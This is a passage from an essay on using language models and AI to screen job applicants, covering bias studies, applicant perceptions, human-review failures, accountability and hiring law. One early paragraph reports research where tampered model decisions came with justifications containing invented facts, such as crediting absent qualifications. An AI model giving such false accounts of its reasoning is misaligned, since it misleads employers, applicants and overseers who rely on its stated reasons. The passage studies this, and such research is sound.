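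Some models also tended to overlook missing qualifications. One model's average score for a software engineer's CV fell from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but it still shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no. When Roy and colleagues asked about each qualification separately, the models detected that a required one was missing between 26% and 87% of the time, depending on the model. A model at the bottom of that range might well pass Ruth, but only because it failed to detect that she has no diploma.

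Roy and colleagues found that the models' stated reasons became unreliable mainly after someone had tampered with a decision, a narrower result than their summary's claim that decisions and reasons often diverge. They examined 2,191 cases in which someone without permission tried to change a decision. In the 93 cases where the attempt succeeded, the justification always contained a new error, such as crediting the applicant with a qualification that was not on the CV. When the decision stayed the same, only 0.4% of justifications contained a new error. This is good news for employers with secure software, although a reason can agree with the CV without being what produced the decision.

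### Bias in language models

Roy and colleagues found little or no overall effect of names associated with race, ethnicity or caste, but individual scores could still differ sharply. One model gave the same weakened CV 55 points under one surname and 78 under another, and in other cases the difference went the other way. This kind of noise doesn't hold back one group as prejudice does, but it is just as bad for the person who gets the lower score.

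Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Roy and colleagues cite a large experiment in which several language models gave higher scores to CVs with women's names and lower scores to those with Black men's names when qualifications were comparable. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another audit of CV scoring, calls the published evidence mixed and hard to interpret. This is partly because researchers tend to test a single condition and rarely confirm that their method could detect bias, so a finding of no bias may only mean that the test missed it.

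Interviews may be worse than CVs in this respect. Akhtar, Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) had language models score employment interviews and found consistent differences between demographic groups, often larger than those in human ratings. Avery and colleagues found the opposite for women and minorities with a different kind of AI, so AI is not consistently more or less biased than people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a large study of hiring algorithms in use, and its conclusions are less reassuring than those of most tests with invented CVs. By contrast, Aka and colleagues cite research by Bo Cowgill in which a machine-learning screener chose better than human reviewers and selected more people with unconventional backgrounds for interviews.

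Overall, Stockdale and colleagues found that models and people agreed closely. The models kept everyone the human raters would have selected when they removed the lowest-scoring quarter of candidates, but matched only about 41% to 62% of the humans' choices when they picked a few people from the top. Akhtar concludes that AI is better suited to narrowing the field than to making the final choice. That may be right, but the comparison assumes that the human choices were correct. Two good evaluators choosing a handful of people from a strong field would also disagree a lot.

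### What applicants think is fair

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is justified. In experiments published in 2020, Newman, Fast and Harmon found that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made the same decisions. People assumed that the algorithm reduced them to numbers and ignored their circumstances and anything hard to quantify, which was reasonable given the software of the time. This objection applies less clearly to a language model that reads Ruth's letter and asks about the boilers, though it might apply again if the model turns her answer into a score out of 100.

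People still strongly prefer some human involvement when asked. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between invented hiring processes whose features varied at random. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a process if it involved a human in any way than if AI decided alone. Previous experience with AI made almost no difference. Explanations, appeals and audits for bias each seemed more valuable when a human was involved, but these effects were only two or three points and became less clear in an alternative analysis.

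Applicants' choices are harder to interpret. When Jabarian and Henkel offered applicants in the Philippines a choice of interviewer, 78% chose the AI. The two results are compatible, because these applicants were choosing only who would interview them. They knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide. Those who chose the AI also had lower test scores on average, so some may have hoped that it would be easier to impress.

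Applicants reacted to the AI interviews about as well as to the human ones. They accepted job offers at similar rates and were about as likely to recommend the firm, although they found the AI less natural to talk to. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% in the human group. These figures reflect applicants' impressions, and humans evaluated both groups in the end, but the difference could matter to a woman who has often felt that an interviewer was biased against her.

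Avery and colleagues measured applicants' dislike of AI evaluators separately from their dislike of automated interviews. Of the applicants who only had to confirm that they were still interested, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those asked to do a live video interview and 40% of those asked to record one without an interviewer. Telling applicants that AI would score the recording, instead of a human, reduced completion by only about three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Applicants apparently disliked the lack of an interviewer much more than being evaluated by AI.

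In a follow-up with 606 people, participants rated the recorded interview 6.6 out of 10 for fairness and the live one 7.8. They also guessed that the employer had invited a larger share of applicants to the recorded interview, so they thought their own chances were worse. Some of what looks like a moral objection to automation may therefore be a sensible doubt about whether the interview is worth half an hour's effort.

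### Why acceptance is not justification

Applicants see only a small part of the hiring process, so their satisfaction is not enough to make an evaluator legitimate. Ruth can tell whether the interviewer was polite and let her finish, but not whether its verdicts predict who will do the job well, or whether it gave the next person with the same CV twenty more points. In Dana and colleagues' experiments, many people preferred an interview with random answers to no interview, so an evaluation can seem valuable even when it contains no information.

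People also accept things for reasons that have little to do with legitimacy. Ruth might choose the AI because it is available at eleven at night, or because she needs the job and doesn't want to seem difficult. Even if choosing the AI counts as consent, the 78% who chose it cannot consent for the other 22%. Satisfaction surveys also tend to miss people who gave up before the end.

Disapproval also does not show that an evaluator lacks authority. Suppose the hospital replaces friendly, unstructured chats with a fixed list of questions and a scoring sheet. Applicants may well like this less, although it should predict job performance better and treats them more equally. Their dislike would not oblige the hospital to go back to the chats.

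Applicants' opinions are still useful evidence. The complaint that Newman and colleagues recorded, that algorithms ignore context, is partly a claim about how a system works, which an employer can test. Applicants' perceptions also affect who can be hired. If half of them abandon the process because they distrust it, even the most accurate evaluator can choose only among the rest. Avery and colleagues found that recorded interviews deterred many of the best-qualified people, and deterred women more than men.

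### What accuracy shows about each virtue

The argument that empathy helps evaluators judge well is now weaker for ordinary applications. The AI in Avery and colleagues' study could not see that anyone was nervous, and presumably felt nothing, but its scores predicted better than those of recruiters who could see and hear the applicants. This is fairly strong evidence that an evaluator can judge well without shared feeling when everyone answers the same questions. It is weaker evidence about cognitive empathy, because none of these experiments checked whether the evaluator had understood an applicant correctly. A model can predict who will find work without any information about why someone has a gap in their work history. Predictive accuracy also has no bearing on whether Ruth is owed an evaluator who takes an interest in her, because any such duty would hold even if those evaluators chose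 worse.

Calibration is the most useful measure of humility, but the hiring experiments mostly recorded scores without asking evaluators how confident they were. Employers usually learn nothing about the people they reject, but Avery and colleagues used LinkedIn to follow applicants whether or not anyone had recommended them. This method could reveal wrongful rejections, at least when the person later found a job, but someone like Ruth, whom every employer might wrongly reject, would still look like a correct rejection. The platforms that Privacy International tested gave unstable scores, and their designers showed a lack of humility by presenting each score as a single number with no margin of error, so recruiters couldn't tell how unreliable it was.

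Averages are least informative about prudence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are as unusual as Ruth. A prudent recruiter judges 8 of those 10 correctly, and 690 of the other 990. A model judges only 3 of the 10 correctly, but 740 of the 990.

| Evaluator | Unusual cases right (of 10) | Ordinary cases right (of 990) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent recruiter | 8 | 690 | 698 |
| Model | 3 | 740 | 743 |
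| Model, with the recruiter judging the unusual cases | 8 | 740 | 748 |

The model is more accurate overall, but the totals, like the results of a test on old applications, don't show how badly it handles applicants like Ruth. A model could equally handle unusual careers better than tired recruiters do, and the totals would not show that either. The combined arrangement in the last row does best, but it depends on identifying which ten applications to pass on, and an evaluator that misjudges unusual cases may also fail to notice that they are unusual.

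## Human review and the right to a human decision

In the usual compromise, the model makes a recommendation about every applicant and a person decides, so no one has to work out which applications are unusual. On paper this fully meets the virtue argument, because the hospital never delegates the decision. If the recruiter has empathy, humility and prudence, it seems the decision about Ruth must benefit from them.

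In practice, whether a person makes the decision depends on how the reviewer uses the model's score. He may treat it as advice, or he may just see a 48 and click "reject". Both would probably count as human review under hospital policy.

### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased recommender. They asked 528 people in the United States to act as recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

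Participants did the first round without AI. In three more rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. A severely biased set recommended both members of one group and neither member of the other. Since participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the results were:

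| AI recommendations | Chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% |
| Severely favouring white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% |
| Severely favouring the other group | 9% |

Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's when the AI was moderately biased. Even participants who called its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when it severely favoured non-white candidates.

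The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents the 90% figure as a sign that people may recognise severe bias, but not strongly enough to cancel it out. However, participants may not have recognised it at all, because each saw only one severely biased round, in which the AI recommended, say, the two white candidates. A fair system that picked two of the four candidates at random would make the same recommendation one time in six. Participants who did not follow the recommendations may just have preferred another CV.

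The design also made it reasonable to follow the AI, since a recommendation is as good a way as any to choose among four equally good candidates. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers would have caught an obvious mistake. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which describes the same experiment, goes beyond the evidence in concluding that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" such biases.

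But real recruiters are often in the same position as these participants. This kind of bias shows up across hundreds of decisions, so even a fair-minded reviewer can't see it when looking at applications one at a time. The hospital needs somebody to analyse the totals, which is a different job from reviewing Ruth's application.

The participants were not professional recruiters, and many may not have been reading closely. They chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, and the researchers excluded those rounds. A tired recruiter might be no more careful. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

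### Recruiters who feel in control

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals about their use of generative AI. Nearly all felt that they made the hiring decisions themselves, but some of their descriptions suggest otherwise. One used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved to interviews. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to. Another saw no need to double-check which applicants her AI filter had removed.

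AI also influenced hiring decisions through earlier steps that people did not think of as decisions. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring sheets, and to summarise interviews for hiring managers, who rarely went back to the transcripts. One director described a team that used an AI-written scoring sheet without checking it properly. The seventh item did not belong there, and the interviewers had not asked about it.

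This is a serious problem for the idea that a human reviewer restores empathy, humility and prudence to the decision. Suppose Ruth tells an AI interviewer about the boilers, but its summary contains only "two-year career break for family reasons". The head of maintenance reads this and rejects her. He may be perceptive and fair, but he never learned the fact that would have engaged his judgement. A reviewer's empathy and prudence can improve a decision only if he sees the evidence itself or can ask for more.

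Some of the judgments that recruiters kept for themselves were not worth keeping, either. When they received many polished applications that they suspected AI had written, several fell back on "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and a sense of who would fit the culture. Lauren Rivera observed something similar at elite firms. AI also helped correct one chief executive's judgment. The executive had not wanted to hire someone whom a colleague already knew, but reconsidered when ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well on the assessments.

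The study is small. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 who chose to take part. They relied on recruiters' own accounts and did not compare decisions made with and without AI, so they can't tell us how often AI changed who got a job. Surati and colleagues do show that feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control. Many participants hadn't freely chosen to use AI. At one company, using it more was a corporate goal for the following year.

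### Why reviewers stop checking

Even a conscientious reviewer has good reason to check less as the model improves. Suppose the model rejects 300 applicants, 15 of them wrongly. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the recruiter needs 50 hours to check them all, or more than three hours for each mistake he finds, assuming he recognises every one. If a better model also rejects 300 applicants but only three wrongly, he needs almost 17 hours for each mistake. The employer will find it much harder to justify reviewing the better model's rejections, though the review matters just as much to those three applicants.

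Humility may make the recruiter check even less, because if he knows that the model is usually more accurate than he is, it seems he should defer to it. A prudent recruiter would make an exception for Ruth, but he has to read her application properly to see that it calls for one.

Besides having him judge a random sample without seeing the model's scores, the hospital could add recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many he catches. Airport security has a similar problem, because screeners look all day for weapons that almost never appear. Some airports project images of weapons onto scans of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how much they miss.

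### Green's case against oversight policies

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials be free to override the algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

Green finds two flaws in policies that rely on human oversight. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight expected of them. Second, as a result, the policies make bad systems look acceptable. When critics object that a tool is inaccurate, the agency can reply that an official has the final say instead of fixing the tool.

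Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

A private employer doesn't answer to voters, but it can still test whether its human reviewers catch errors. The hospital could take 200 old applications, attach wrong recommendations to 20 of them and give the whole set to its recruiters. Human review is a real safeguard if they correct 18, but if they correct only two, it is true but misleading to tell applicants that "a person makes every decision".

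Green mainly argues against assuming that oversight works, and this criticism does not show that review is always useless. A recruiter can easily check a claim that Ruth has no certificate, because the certificate is in her file, but a claim that she is unsuitable is much harder to check. Removing the recruiter would also have a drawback, since he may be the only person Ruth can reach when something has gone wrong.

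### Crumple zones and ethics sinks

A reviewer who can't catch the model's mistakes may still take the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, they absorb the blame and so protect the system, despite having had little control over it.

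One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators relied on misleading readings, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. A newspaper soon ran a headline saying the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

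The recruiter could end up in a similar position. The hospital gives him a score without the evidence behind it and expects him to finish sixty applications by five o'clock. When Ruth complains, the hospital says he should have looked more carefully.

Schmitz and Bryson describe a different way to lose track of responsibility. In what they call an ethics sink, people mistakenly treat the AI as a moral agent, which hides the fact that no human is answering for the decision. The hospital creates an ethics sink if it tells Ruth only that "the system decided." In a moral crumple zone, people do blame a human, but the wrong one.

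They argue that an AI system can't fill this role because accountability works through penalties that people want to avoid, such as losing a job or a promotion. Someone could train a machine to avoid penalties too, but its operators could remove that aversion at any time. An accountable person needs both something to lose and the discretion to act differently, and someone in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but lacks that discretion.

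Their framework for public bodies sets three conditions for using AI:

- Clear and just lines of accountability must lead to human beings.
- The people who use a system must be able to verify that it is working correctly.
- The system must not weaken the organisation's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

The second condition is the hardest to meet in hiring. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of an AI system that highlights points of dispute between two documents, which a person can check by reading them. Nobody can check a verdict of "unsuitable" that way, because the hospital will never learn how Ruth would have done in the job. They allow verification within a range of certainty fixed in advance, so careful trials might be enough. If they are not, the recruiter's own rejections don't meet the condition either.

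### Controlling a decision and authoring it

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) mainly argues that a recruiter can have full control over a decision and still not make it his own. In its central case, a firm trains a model on its old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter sees the model's ranking, can override it at any time, and signs off each decision.

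Meaningful human control, an influential standard, requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to someone who properly understands it. Walton argues that the firm could meet both conditions without anyone having decided what "high performer" ought to mean. The vendor chose a target, the details came from old records, and the recruiter took the ranking as evidence.

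Authoring a decision, on this account, means exercising judgement one can answer for at five points: what the system is for, what counts as a good output, how to check outputs, whether to act on a particular output, and whether to take responsibility for the result. People can settle the first two once, long before an application arrives, but the other three come up again in each case. A doctor who uses AI to draft her notes can author them in this sense. Her profession has set the standard for a good record, and she checks each draft against what happened in the consultation and signs it as her own.

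Suppose the hospital buys a product that marks people down for employment gaps. The recruiter can override it, but nobody at the hospital has asked whether a gap should count against a maintenance planner. If the head of maintenance considers the question, decides that only a loss of skill matters, and has the product changed, the standard is the hospital's own, even if a model applies it. Walton calls this adopting a standard rather than merely buying one.

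This helps explain what is wrong with relying on a signature, and it also directs attention to the people who choose and configure the software. Walton expects the blame to fall instead on the recruiter, the most junior person involved, because the recruiter is the last to handle the decision and the easiest to replace. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, this recruiter has plenty of control, but the judgement is missing.

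It is less clear what an applicant loses when nobody has authored the standard. Walton accepts that an authored standard can be wrong and an unauthored one right. If the hospital happens to buy a product with a good standard, and it assesses Ruth correctly, her complaint can't be about accuracy. Perhaps she is complaining that nobody can explain to her why the standard is what it is, or change it if she has a good objection. But then it would be enough for someone to understand the standard well enough to defend or revise it, whereas Walton insists that someone must have confronted the choice. That seems too demanding for an old requirement such as the diploma, which may have been in the advertisement since before any of the current staff arrived.

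Walton declares a business interest as the founder of Surmado, which builds systems for coordinating AI tools in small businesses. The argument suits such a company because it permits a great deal of automation as long as somebody sets the standards. But the paper says its criticism also applies to Walton's own commercial work, and readers can assess the reasoning themselves because it doesn't rest on new data.

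Authorship gives the virtue argument only limited support. It requires someone's judgement, but that "someone" could be the hospital as an institution. A callous manager could also author a standard as fully as a kind one. Walton leaves open whether a future machine could author a decision.

### The claimed right to a human decision

Some philosophers think that people should have a right to a human decision, whether or not a human would decide better. Susienka defends this right for at least some high-stakes decisions, arguing that someone should bear their moral weight, and wants public debate to settle which decisions it covers. Susienka also notes that courts were supposed to use COMPAS alongside other evidence but have often based decisions on it alone. A right to a human decision would therefore have to guarantee more than a person's formal approval of the software's result.

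Susienka cites two other advocates, the philosopher John Tasioulas and the law professor Aziz Huq. Tasioulas argues that debates about AI judges focus too much on whether their rulings would be correct. He thinks the process matters too, including whether the court can explain a ruling, whether someone answers for it, and whether judge and defendant stand in a reciprocal relationship. He does not conclude from this that a machine could never properly replace a judge.

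Huq is a surprising choice of ally. The title of Huq's 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*, sounds like a defence, but the article argues against any general right of this kind. It considers four possible justifications:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. Whether they are depends on the task, and often they are not.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in hearing reasons. But human officials often deny them both, and an institution can provide for both around a machine.
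- Machine decisions might be insufficiently reasoned or individual. Human decisions rely on generalisations too.
- Machine decisions might harm people other than the person judged. This could justify regulating particular systems, but hardly a right that belongs to each individual.

Huq concludes that people would usually be better off with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court. Huq means this right to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination, as well as whether the machine's confidence matches its accuracy. The article is about decisions by the state, where the case for a human decision is presumably strongest. If Huq is right about those decisions, a general right to a human decision in private hiring looks even harder to defend.

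Susienka could fairly reply that none of the four justifications is quite the one about moral weight. But that reply supports a right to a human decision only where the stakes are high enough, and the stakes of a single job application probably aren't.

A right to a human decision could mean that Ruth is entitled to have a person decide from the start, to opt out of the automated process, or to appeal to a person afterwards. Appeals cost the least to run, but they help only those who use them. Suppose the model rejects 370 people, 20 of them wrongly, and one in ten appeals. If people with good grounds are no more likely to appeal than the rest, the reviewer sees 37 cases, including only two of the 20 mistakes, and the other 18 people never find out that they were wrongly rejected. Telling applicants the main reason for their rejection would help, because Ruth would then know to mention the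 boilers.

### What European law protects

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Exceptions include cases where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

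If "solely" is read literally, employers can avoid the rule by adding a human signature. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by saying that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Surati and colleagues point out that a rule about the final decision can still miss AI's influence on the job description, the questions and the summary. The right to put one's point of view does more for applicants like Ruth. It doesn't require reviewers to be empathetic, but an empathetic reviewer can use what the applicant says to understand their situation.

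In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to use a human signature on a decision as a defence. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, with the agency denying that it had decided anything and the bank unable to explain the score.

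The case was about credit, but the same reasoning seems to cover a vendor's suitability score that employers nearly always follow. Under that reasoning, the legal question depends on how people use a score, regardless of how its role is officially described. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues illustrates how people can rely heavily on a recommendation while believing they are deciding for themselves.

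The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Many of its requirements protect accuracy. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design for an appropriate level of accuracy. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Applicants can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them.

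Article 14 comes closest to protecting a virtue. Providers must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and decide not to use its output. These abilities are part of humility and prudence. But, as Walton observes, the article secures the capacity to oversee a system without ensuring that anyone uses it. For example, a recruiter could complete the training and still reject Ruth in ten seconds.

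Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. Employers should check the current text before relying on either date.

### American rules and Mobley v. Workday

American law concentrates more on discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids selection methods that disproportionately exclude people by race or sex, among other grounds, unless the employer can justify them as a business necessity. This applies to both recruiters' hunches and models. Because the rule concerns disparities between groups, it wouldn't help Ruth if the model misjudged marine engineers of every race and sex equally.

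Colorado went further in 2024. As enacted, its AI law (SB24-205) required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. It also entitled rejected applicants to the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The reasons and the chance to correct data seem more valuable than the review, because they give the reviewer a specific mistake to look for. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and efforts to revise the law have continued, so here too the current text matters more than the original.

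One of California's two sets of rules comes from its Civil Rights Council. These regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that employment discrimination law covers automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count as evidence in a dispute. The regulations protect against discrimination and make it easier to prove, but they contain little about the human reviewer.

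The other set of rules, from the state's privacy agency, covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is probably the clearest legal attempt to distinguish judgement from routine sign-off, though an employer could still meet the test with a competent reviewer who makes the wrong decision. Businesses already using such technology for decisions like hiring have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only to certain businesses, so they generally would not cover a non-profit hospital.

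The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

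Workday argued that it only sells software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed, on a preliminary basis, as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

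Under the theory, delegation depends on what the software does. If the theory holds, a vendor whose product rejects people can't avoid liability merely by calling the product a tool in its contract. The theory doesn't suggest that a person should have made the decisions instead. A careful human reviewer who rejected older applicants because of their age would also break the law, and so would the employer who hired him to check the machine.
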